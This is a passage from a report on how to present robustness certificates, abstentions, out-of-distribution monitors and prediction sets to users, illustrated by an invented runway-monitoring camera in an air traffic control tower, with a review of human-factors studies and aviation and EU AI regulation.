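Cullen, Montague and colleagues suggest that a missing certificate is the only reliable signal anyone can act on. A missing certificate means that no guarantee applies, but it is poor evidence that the label is wrong, and the signal may come far too often. If the hypothetical runway camera checked one frame a second and 20% of frames got no certificate at the supplier's chosen radius, the controller would receive 720 warnings an hour, nearly all about ordinary frames.

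Abstentions are rarer, but the 1% rate that Cohen and colleagues measured with 10,000 noisy copies would still produce 36 an hour in the tower.

### A badge, a radius or a warning

A permanent "certified" badge can't help a controller tell a good frame from a bad one, because it never changes, even in the first snowfall. At most it affects how much people trust the system in general, and experiments on labels have produced conflicting results on whether it does.

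A controller has no use for the radius, even though it changes from frame to frame. The invented empty runway and the runway with an unfamiliar grey robot on it both had a radius of 0.64. Cullen, Montague and colleagues point out that a radius of 2 means little unless you know the data, because the images in a collection might all lie within that distance of each other, or none might. They say small radii could help rank inputs by risk, since altered images tend to lie near a decision boundary, but they call this a heuristic with no theory behind it. An engineer might still find it useful to log the radii, because a sudden drop in the daily average could be worth investigating.

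The third design shows a warning only when the model abstains or the system leaves its operational design domain, the stated conditions it was built for. This is the most promising of the three for a controller, because each warning can be paired with an action. But people will take the absence of a warning to mean that all is well, which is justified only if the mechanism that triggers warnings is reliable.

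### How a monitor recognises unfamiliar images

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes monitors that could make that decision. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss flight software company, ran the study jointly. Its main example is a camera system that spots other aircraft. Any accuracy figure for such a system depends on the assumption that the images it receives in service come from the same distribution as its test images. An out-of-distribution monitor checks this assumption while the system runs.

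The simplest monitors compare known conditions, such as altitude, location or time of day, with the range in the development data. Others measure the image's brightness (the average pixel value), contrast (the standard deviation of the pixel values) and entropy (how random the pixel values are, which indicates how much texture the image has).

These measures can't describe everything that might be odd about an image, and most statistical tests can't directly handle the 786,432 values in a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels. Developers can therefore train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and then tries to rebuild the image from it. The monitor can test whether an image's code looks typical of the training images.

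Reducing an image to a few numbers discards information, so an unfamiliar image can still produce ordinary numbers. If the numbers don't fit the expected distribution, though, the image doesn't either. The distant 25-pixel vehicle described earlier changes the average brightness of the invented runway frame by only 0.0000025, too little for any monitor to detect. In a 10-by-10-pixel tile that contains the whole vehicle, the average changes by 0.025.

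Cima and colleagues recommend local measurements of this kind for spotting aircraft. In one of their pictures, a helicopter takes up a single pixel out of 12 million. They also warn about automatic correction. If software brightens a dark picture before the monitor measures it, the brightness will look normal even though the detail is missing.

A monitor can't determine with certainty whether an image is familiar, so it may raise an alarm over a familiar image or pass an unfamiliar one. A single accuracy figure wouldn't show how these errors affect the controller. Suppose the tower's monitor wrongly flags one familiar frame in 1,000 and catches 90% of unfamiliar ones, which make up one frame in 10,000. In an eight-hour shift of 28,800 frames, it would raise about 29 false alarms and fewer than three true ones, so about one alarm in 12 would be true.

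The supplier could require three flagged frames in a row before the alarm sounds. If false alarms were independent, that would cut their rate from one in 1,000 to one in a billion, but successive video frames are nearly identical, so the real gain would be much smaller. According to the study, an error in the main network caused by an isolated quirk may vanish in the next frame, while one caused by conditions that were scarce in training will probably persist. Waiting a few frames therefore removes some glitches but doesn't solve the problem of snow.

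There should also be a figure for the cases the monitor misses. Cima and colleagues call for a careful estimate of the probability that it will miss an unfamiliar image, because no performance guarantee covers such an image.

The study questions whether a good monitor can make an untrusted network safe. It discusses an automated taxiing system that stops the aircraft if navigation sensors show it straying, if a conventional vision program's output conflicts with the network's, or if an autoencoder flags the image as unfamiliar. The system's designers did not rely on the autoencoder to enforce safety. Stopping on a runway may also be dangerous, and recognising danger can be as hard as the original task. Even a perfect monitor would ensure only that someone notices the failures. The study recommends holding the network, the monitor and the software that tracks objects between frames to a high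 standard of assurance as a combined system.

If a monitor switches the label off in heavy snow, the tower controller has to do the work unaided when the video is hardest to read and delays are probably mounting. The deployer would have to plan staffing and traffic for those hours as if the tool didn't exist.

### When the model declines to answer

Developers often assume that when an AI gives no answer, people will decide as they would have without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. Each clinician made treatment decisions for nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, based on real patients. They had no AI for the first three cases. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw an AI's scores for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary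 disease. The other 134 saw the same scores except where the AI was likely to mislead them, in which case the screen read "the model defers to you".

The results below cover only the conditions for which the AI's score was wrong or the system would have withheld it.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
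| Score shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Score withheld, with the message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the scores brought unneeded treatments back to the usual level, but clinicians still missed more of the needed ones than they did without AI, a statistically significant increase. The remaining gap in overall accuracy, 55% against 62%, was not statistically significant.

The clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the AI had found nothing, or they may have concentrated on the conditions that still had scores. A correct explanation, given once, did not prevent the problem, even though they had to tick a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" before continuing the survey.

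A missed treatment corresponds to a missed vehicle, the error that matters most in the invented tower. The risk is probably greatest if the screen labels several areas, because a taxiway marked "occupied" could draw attention away from a runway with no label. A display for a single runway may be safer. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a conservation task, in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none. In that experiment, deferring to those people reduced the harm from wrong predictions.

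Their experiment also made abstention more accurate than it would be in a real system. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to hide, so they hid every wrong score, and only about 11% of the hidden scores were right. A runway model that abstains based on its own noisy votes would still show some confident mistakes.

### Confidence scores and prediction sets

A supplier might prefer to show a percentage, such as "clear, 97%". That figure is accurate only if the model is right on 97% of the frames where it appears, a property called calibration. Cima and colleagues note that modern networks are often badly calibrated. Developers can rescale the scores afterwards using labelled images, but Cima and colleagues treat the scores as meaningful only for images like those in the training data. If the training data included no snow, a false "clear" could carry a high percentage when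 snow first falls.

Experts can also agree with a wrong answer when they see an uncertainty score. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts judged a model's labels for pictures of blood cells. They agreed with wrong labels in 12 of 30 responses. However, half of the wrong labels had low uncertainty scores, so the display itself encouraged some of those mistakes. The study had only five participants and no comparison group without scores, so it can't show whether the scores helped.

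Another option is to list every label that the model finds plausible. Conformal prediction builds such prediction sets with a statistical guarantee:

P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the share of sets that may miss the true label. To set α at 0.05, the developer might take 99 labelled images that the model wasn't trained on. For each image, the developer subtracts the model's probability for the true label from 1, then finds the 95th smallest of the 99 results. If that result is 0.8, every future set will include all labels that the model gives a probability above 0.2. An uncertain model spreads its probability over several labels, so its sets tend to be larger.

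Users can read too much into this guarantee as easily as into a robustness certificate. It is an average over many images and assumes that new images resemble the 99. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) adds that the theorem holds for any number of labelled images, which may lead users to think the number doesn't matter. The theorem averages over all the collections of images a hospital might have drawn, but the hospital has only one. With 19 images, the average is still at least 95%, but the hospital's own prediction sets have about a one-in-seven chance of containing the correct label less than 90% of the time. The paper warns that relying blindly on the theory can create "an unwarranted sense of safety".

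However, people can use these sets well. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave each of 450 people one of three tasks: naming objects glimpsed for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. Some had no help, some always saw the model's top three labels, and some saw conformal sets. Those who saw conformal sets did best on all three tasks, outscoring the top-three group by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. The sets didn't consistently make people faster.

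The researchers told participants how often the sets contained the right answer. For conformal sets, the stated figures were 94%, 92% and 98% on the three tasks, and participants given those sets chose a label from them 95%, 92% and 99% of the time. On average, they relied on the guarantee about as much as was warranted. This is some of the best evidence that people don't always over-trust a statistical guarantee, though matching averages don't prove that participants chose labels outside the set in the right cases.

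The results are more mixed for unfamiliar images. For *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label ImageNet photographs, most of which the researchers had degraded with heavy blur, frost or artificial snow. On degraded images that were still easy for the model, people were right 89.6% of the time when shown the model's single best answer and 79.5% when shown a prediction set.

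On one group of hard spoiled images, where the sets averaged 30 labels, accuracy was 45.1% with a set, 23.6% with no help and 16.9% with the single answer, so people did worse with the single answer than with no help. On the hard images with the largest sets, averaging 91 labels, sets did not improve accuracy (51.1% with a set, 52.2% with no help). The sets for the hard spoiled images used in the experiment still contained the true label 90% of the time, although the theorem no longer applied. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether sets would help if that share fell.

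Much of this benefit would disappear on the hypothetical runway display, which has only two labels, because a set containing both "clear" and "occupied" gives the controller no information. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) makes the same point about a two-label diagnosis from tissue images, and notes that two labels out of seven can still narrow down a skin complaint. Similarly, a runway model with more categories could return "vehicle or person", which would at least establish that something was there. The paper also observes that a model may rarely defer because it returns nearly every label instead, so a buyer should ask how often the model does each.

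It is also unclear how a person should use a prediction set, and a controller under time pressure shouldn't have to work that out. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that theory doesn't settle how best to use one.

### How controllers responded to machine-learning advice

The participants in the studies of abstention and prediction sets were clinicians and members of the public. MAHALO, an EU-funded project, worked with air traffic controllers, but it tested explanations of advice rather than displays of uncertainty. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analyse results from 32 of them.

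The controllers first resolved 36 conflicts between aircraft by hand. Weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that recommended turns. Its recommendations followed the controller's own habits, the group's habits, or a calculated optimum based on neither. Each appeared as a simple line, a line with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or a line with both the diagram and a written explanation that included the intended distance between the aircraft.

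Controllers did not always prefer personalised advice. In one Italian scenario, they agreed most with the calculated optimum and changed its intended distance by an average of 0.54 nautical miles, compared with 1.62 for the personalised advice. In one Swedish scenario, they changed the optimum by an average of 2.02 miles and the personalised advice by 0.70. The optimum differed between the two countries, and the researchers had too little data to train stable personal models, so they built the models from patterns in each controller's earlier solutions.

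Explanations had no significant overall effect, though controllers tended to respond less positively when they saw more detail. Westin and colleagues think the detail made disagreements easier to see. In one scenario with the fullest explanation, controllers whose usual separation was close to the advised one typically kept it, while the others changed it by a median of 2.57 miles. This is encouraging, despite the lower agreement, because those controllers were checking the advice against their own judgement. But the simulations measured responses to reasonable advice, so they didn't test whether an explanation would help a controller catch a dangerous error.

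CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, an EU summary of the project, also says that controllers were reluctant to base decisions on the system's output without inspecting it first. That habit would protect the invented tower as long as controllers had time for it. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, report that controllers in a hurry generally want a workable solution and may not want to work through layers of explanation. They recommend keeping detailed explanations for planning and other work without tight deadlines, which would rule out explaining a threat model during a landing clearance.

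### Teaching controllers where the tool fails

Training is a better place for that paragraph, but it should describe conditions instead of giving one average. Suppose the invented camera is right 99.9% of the time on a dry runway and 80% of the time in snow, and snow accounts for 2% of its operating hours. Its average accuracy is 99.5%, and a trainee who learns only that figure has no reason to behave differently when it snows.

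An overall accuracy figure can leave users unaware of where a model performs poorly. In the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues, participants knew how often the sets were right overall, but not that the model was poor at recognising bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and mobile phones. On those objects, people with the model's help tended to do worse than people without it. This finding comes from an unplanned analysis, and the researchers did not test whether a warning about the weak categories would have helped.

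Experience may help people interpret an abstention. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, 78 clinicians had used a decision-support tool at work and 181 had not. When the AI deferred, missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points in the experienced group and by 13 points in the other. The researchers didn't test this difference for statistical significance, and the experienced clinicians were more likely to be older, male and physicians. The researchers suggest that formal training might reduce the problem, which seems plausible but is unproven.

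In the invented tower, instructors could replay recorded traffic and insert a false "clear" in snow, the grey robot, and a long abstention with a vehicle on the runway. Controllers would then see in one afternoon failures that might otherwise take months to encounter. Instructors should also say how often each failure occurs in service, because the exercise would make failures look common and controllers might learn to ignore a label that is usually right.

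### The runway display, redesigned

The first version of the invented screen read "CLEAR (certified)". The new one has no badge, radius or percentage. Its wording is also invented, and the table's last column shows which choices experiments support.

| State | Words on the screen | Evidence for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, nothing found | CAMERA AI: NOTHING DETECTED | Wording untested |
| Normal, something found | CAMERA AI: OBJECT ON RUNWAY | Wording untested |
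| Abstaining | CAMERA AI: NO ANSWER. RUNWAY MAY BE OCCUPIED | Clinicians tested a message of deferral, with mixed results; the second sentence is untested |
| Out of domain, cause known | CAMERA AI OFF: SNOW. CHECK RUNWAY YOURSELF | Members of the public did better with no answer than with a poor one on some spoiled images; wording untested |
| Out of domain, cause unknown | CAMERA AI OFF: UNFAMILIAR IMAGE. CHECK RUNWAY YOURSELF | As above |

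"Nothing detected" replaces "clear" because it describes what the model did and leaves the controller to judge the state of the runway. "Clear" also sounds too much like "cleared", the word for permission to land. The message shown when the model abstains mentions a possible obstruction because clinicians missed more treatments when the AI deferred to them. This wording might cause needless go-arounds, and a simulator trial would have to measure that.

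The out-of-domain message names a cause when a simple check, such as a weather report, has triggered it. An autoencoder usually can't identify a cause, so the second version of the message says the cause is unknown. If the monitor stops working, the label should turn off too, since the controller would otherwise take the lack of a warning as approval. A frozen picture needs a separate equipment alarm, because checking the same video would be useless.

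When the model abstains, the display should remove the old label at once, but it could wait three seconds before showing the message. The delay would reduce flicker and nuisance alarms by keeping a single odd frame from triggering the message, but operators would have no explanation during those three seconds. Controllers may tolerate some false alarms, as US controllers did with their conflict alerts. But those controllers had their own view of the traffic, and their alerts were right far more often than those of a monitor whose alarms are wrong 11 times in 12.

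A cautious setting also has drawbacks. The clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred, at 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 with no AI. If the label were off for much of the winter, controllers might stop looking at it even on days when it could have caught a vehicle they had missed. The deployer has to weigh both errors when choosing the monitor's threshold, and the right setting for a quiet airfield with one daily flight may be wrong for a busy one.

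## What documents and rules require suppliers to state

The deployer can choose that threshold sensibly only if the supplier discloses how it tested the model and where the model fails. In the invented chain from a research paper to the controller's screen, the brochure left out the words "spring and summer", and nobody further along could have restored them. A document that stays with the product can keep such conditions attached to the claim only if somebody reads it.

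### Model cards and instructions for use

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A card lists the version, the intended uses and the uses the developer advises against. It also describes the test data and breaks the results down by the conditions likely to affect them. A card for the hypothetical runway camera would give separate results for dry, wet and snow-covered runways. If the supplier had never tested the camera in snow, the reader would see that the result was missing, which an overall average could hide.

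In practice, developers often leave out the information a deployer most needs. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (*What's documented in AI?*, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, while limitations and evaluation were among the sections they skipped most often. Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found a moderate association between the new cards and more downloads. People may well notice a card, but a download doesn't show that they understood the model's limitations. The extra downloads could even reflect mild false assurance, if a thorough-looking card makes a model seem better than it is.

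Instructions for use go to the organisation that runs a product and explain both what the product does and what the organisation should do. Reading them may not be enough either. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, a correct explanation didn't prevent the missed treatments, even though the clinicians read it during the same survey. A controller, by contrast, might have read the camera's instructions months earlier.

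### Safety cases and the assumptions in them

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a given use. It starts from a broad claim, such as "the runway label does not make landings more dangerous", and divides this into smaller claims until each one rests on a test, a proof or a procedure. The certificate would support one of the smallest claims, that an attacker can't switch certain labels with tiny changes to the pixels. An assessor could then see how many other claims still lacked support. Christensen and colleagues cite a literature review of safety-critical machine learning, which found that formal verification, runtime monitoring and restrictions on a system's architecture each meet only some of the objectives for approval, and that none is sufficient at every level of risk.

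Assumptions need particular care because they can stop being true without anyone noticing. One remedy is to give each assumption an owner, a check and a consequence if it proves false. Four entries for the invented tower might read as follows.

| Assumption | Owner | Check | If false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The video is live and unaltered | Deployer's engineers | Signed timestamp on every frame | Label off, equipment alarm |
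| Conditions match those in the tests | Shift supervisor | Weather report and image monitor | Label off, traffic reduced if necessary |
| The smallest relevant object is large enough in the picture | Supplier | A person stands at the far end of the runway during installation | No label for that part of the runway |
| Controllers check the video before each landing | Tower manager | Regular observation and simulator sessions | Retraining, or removal of the label |

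The last row matters because the rest of the argument probably depends on it, and the supplier can't guarantee it.

A safety case can also create false assurance. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft type had a recently completed safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. They had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and anyone who read the file could have seen these gaps. A table of assumptions would give no better assurance if its owners treated it as paperwork.

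### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

EASA is still developing its requirements for AI, and its main technical guidance is a series of concept papers. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), EASA was already applying them to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular product. The second issue, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them, which would include the runway label. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue for comment until 12 August. It adds more highly automated systems and techniques such as reinforcement learning.

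The rulemaking began with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU AI Act. The NPA is a general framework, and *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would build it into the regulations for each area of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving toward such requirements.

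EASA gives its clearest short account of what it wants to know in a paper prepared for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that month. EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask an applicant what the limits of the system's intended domain are, "What should the system not be used for?", whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases, and how it connects to the safety assessment. Users need information about the system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. The paper warns that operators may over-trust or under-trust a system and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". A supplier who answered these questions properly would have prevented most of the losses in the invented chain. But the paper offers the questions as a basis for discussion and doesn't require any supplier to answer them.

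EASA also uses "robustness" to mean more than a certificate covers. In the second concept paper, it means maintaining performance under all foreseeable conditions. The paper distinguishes a model's stability, which is how it responds to small changes, from its robustness in adverse conditions. A certificate is evidence about stability. If the runway camera's supplier used one to answer a general question about robustness, the answer would not cover adverse conditions.

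Checking a system across its full operating limits can require more test data than a supplier has. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA expects evidence that verification is complete across the operational design domain, with no gaps in safety. One suggested method divides the range of conditions into boxes and checks the data and the model's stability in each. Suppose the runway supplier splits five conditions, such as light, visibility, rain, wind and season, into four bands each. That makes 1,024 boxes, so even if each of the supplier's 1,000 test frames fell in a different box, 24 would be empty. Ten conditions would make over a million boxes.

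### The draft standard ARP6983/ED-324

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a standard for aircraft and air traffic systems that use machine learning, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

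SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, describes a first edition limited to models that learned from labelled examples and don't go on learning in service. Requirements for performance and data quality come from the system containing the model, and become stricter as the possible effect on safety grows. Information security and human factors are out of scope, so the first edition would not cover deliberate tampering, which robustness certificates are meant to address, or how operators interpret what they see. Working groups were preparing separate reports on both subjects, which were also still drafts.

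Aviation engineers assign each component an assurance level according to how bad its failure could be. Level A is the most demanding, and the draft standard goes only up to level C, or the equivalent levels for ground systems. A false "clear" in the invented tower could contribute to a collision, which suggests a more demanding level than the draft covers. The deployer might argue for a lower level because the controller also watches the video. The system's eligibility for the standard would then depend on controllers not trusting the label too much.

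The presentation describes a deployed model as either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified", which could easily mislead an outsider. The same slide explains that safety in machine learning means performance at set thresholds with an accepted level of error. A "correct" model is therefore one that makes few enough mistakes, but a controller told that the model is correct might expect none.

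### The FAA manual and HUCAN

The FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (July 2026) instructs employees and contractors of the agency's Air Traffic Organization on how to manage the risk of changes to the national airspace system. They describe the system, identify hazards, then analyse, assess and treat the risk. They also predict the remaining risk, plan how to monitor it, and have it accepted by someone with the authority to do so. The table of contents has no entry for AI, machine learning or robustness. A certificate would presumably count as one possible control on a hazard, and its value would depend on how precisely the staff described that hazard, since a description such as "tampering with the video" would be too broad.

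Parts of the manual could help catch a misreading later. It covers what to do if the remaining risk turns out to be worse than predicted, and controllers can report safety concerns confidentially. It also states that operations that complied with the rules have sometimes introduced risk. A separate office, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, independently oversees the Air Traffic Organization, which partly addresses the concern that the FAA supervises itself when it runs a tool such as SMART.

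HUCAN (Holistic Unified Certification Approach for Novel systems based on advanced automation) is an EU-funded research project on approving highly automated air traffic systems. It aimed to develop an approval method and guidelines that would let designers plan for approval from the start. That could help with the timing problem in the invented tower, where the assessor sees the supplier's claims only after the deployer has bought the camera. Because it is a research project, HUCAN doesn't oblige suppliers to state anything about robustness, operating limits or use.

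### Articles 13 to 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains the most explicit legal duties to tell users about an AI system's limits. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to come with concise, complete, correct and clear instructions. These must state the system's intended purpose and the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect. They must also state any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels, which for the runway camera would include snow.

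Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Awareness is a modest goal, though, because experienced controllers in a simulator came to depend on an imperfect aid.

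Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its wording is another source of confusion. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and lists backups and fail-safe plans as possible remedies, so "robustness" there means something close to fault tolerance. Adversarial examples appear in the next paragraph, on cybersecurity. A supplier who offered a robustness certificate as proof of "robustness" under Article 15 would be addressing the wrong paragraph, and making almost the same mistake that Mohapatra and colleagues feared an inexperienced user would make.

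None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, and left the wording of Articles 13 to 15 unchanged.

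Even then, they will mostly not apply to aviation. Products covered by the laws listed in Section B of Annex I are, for most purposes, not directly subject to the Act, and the entry there for the main aviation regulation concerns drones. Annex III includes safety components for managing road traffic but not air traffic. The hypothetical runway camera would therefore probably never have to meet Articles 13 to 15 directly.

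The Act would apply to it indirectly. When the European Commission adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* sets out the July changes, which extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, including ones on aerodromes and air traffic controllers. The Commission can adapt the requirements to aviation, so a supplier will need to read the resulting aviation rule.

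A supplier might try to avoid the label "safety component" by describing the camera as a convenience feature. The July amendments exclude AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as user assistance, but include any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A false "clear" seems likely to be such a failure.

The amendments also rewrote Article 4, on AI literacy. Organisations that provide or use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding. An air traffic control tower could therefore comply even if one of its controllers thinks "certified" means "correct".

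### The ISO/IEC and NIST documents

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) is an international standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. One property it describes is stability, which means that the output stays the same over a defined set of inputs. The assessor has to define that set before attempting a proof. The standard helps a supplier carry out and document the proof, but it doesn't set a minimum radius for a runway camera. A buyer who read "robustness assessed to ISO/IEC 24029-2" in a brochure would learn how the supplier had assessed the model, but not how large a change the model could withstand.

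The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It distinguishes evasion, in which an attacker alters the input to a working model, from poisoning, which corrupts the training data or the model, and from attacks that extract private information. It lists randomized smoothing and formal verification among the defences against evasion, and notes that verification is computationally demanding, hard to scale and supports only some network operations. The taxonomy is voluntary, but a deployer could still use it as a checklist and ask a supplier to state its protection against each type of attack. A supplier who had to write "none" beside poisoning could no longer claim protection against "tampering" without qualification.

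### A scope statement for the runway camera

A supplier could give the deployer and the safety assessor a page like the one below. The camera, wording and figures are invented. Nobody has tested whether this proposed format prevents misreading.

| Line | Statement |
|---|---|
| **Model version** | Runway label model 2.3, smoothed with σ = 0.5, on the computer supplied with it. Any change to the model, software or computer suspends this statement. |
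| **What we guarantee** | For 700 of 1,000 stored test frames, the label was correct and no change smaller than 0.5 in ℓ2 distance can alter it. For a single pixel, that means up to 127 brightness steps out of 255. The camera does not certify live frames. |
| **Confidence** | Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being false. |
| **Conditions** | This airfield, April to September, daylight, no fog, clean lens. |
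| **Not covered** | Everything else, including snow, camera movement, larger changes to the picture, frozen or replaced video, and corrupted training data. |
| **Does this mean the label is right?** | No. The model labelled 12 of 400 occupied test frames "clear", and 9 of those wrong labels had certificates. It may miss small or faint objects. |
| **What the controller must do** | Check the video before every landing clearance. Treat a missing label as a possible obstruction. Report wrong labels. |
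| **Regulatory approval** | This statement is not an approval. Deployer to enter the authority's decision and the permitted use. |
| **Owner and expiry** | Supplier's safety manager. Expires 30 September. |

The version line is there because a certificate applies to one exact model. Cima and colleagues call it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold when the model is moved from the development computer to the one used in operation. Naming the smoothed model also stops the supplier from running the faster base classifier without saying so.

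The guarantee gives a count of frames because readers could take "70% guaranteed" to mean that the camera resists 70% of attacks. The translation into brightness steps helps assessors who don't work with ℓ2 distances. The sentence about live frames rules out a screen that reads "CLEAR (certified)".

The confidence line refers only to the certificates. The chance of a false "clear" is separate and much larger. In the test it was 3% of occupied frames, but with only 400 such frames, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1.5% and 5%.

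The conditions describe the operational design domain, including the season, which the brochure omitted. The exclusions begin with "everything else" because no list could be complete, and a reader might assume that anything unlisted was covered.

The line on correctness gives the number of certified mistakes, which may be easier to understand than a definition of stability. It also warns about small objects because a certificate for an empty frame can guarantee that the system wrongly outputs "clear" when such an object is present. At a radius of 0.5, this includes a 24-pixel object that differs from the tarmac by 0.1 in brightness. The deployer can compare that size with how large a person looks at the far end of the runway.

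Controllers need only the conditions and the line about their own task, which belong in their training and on a card beside the screen. The approval line distinguishes the two meanings of "certified" and lets the deployer record a narrower permission, such as daylight use only. Because of the expiry date, the owner must review the page again before the first snow.

The format has drawbacks. In the studies by de Almeida and colleagues, extra detail on a label increased trust, so a full page of qualifications might reassure some readers. Publishing σ and a radius also helps an attacker slightly, though much less than publishing a certificate for every frame would. A supplier has little reason to volunteer that nine wrong labels had certificates, so the deployer would probably have to make the page a condition of purchase.
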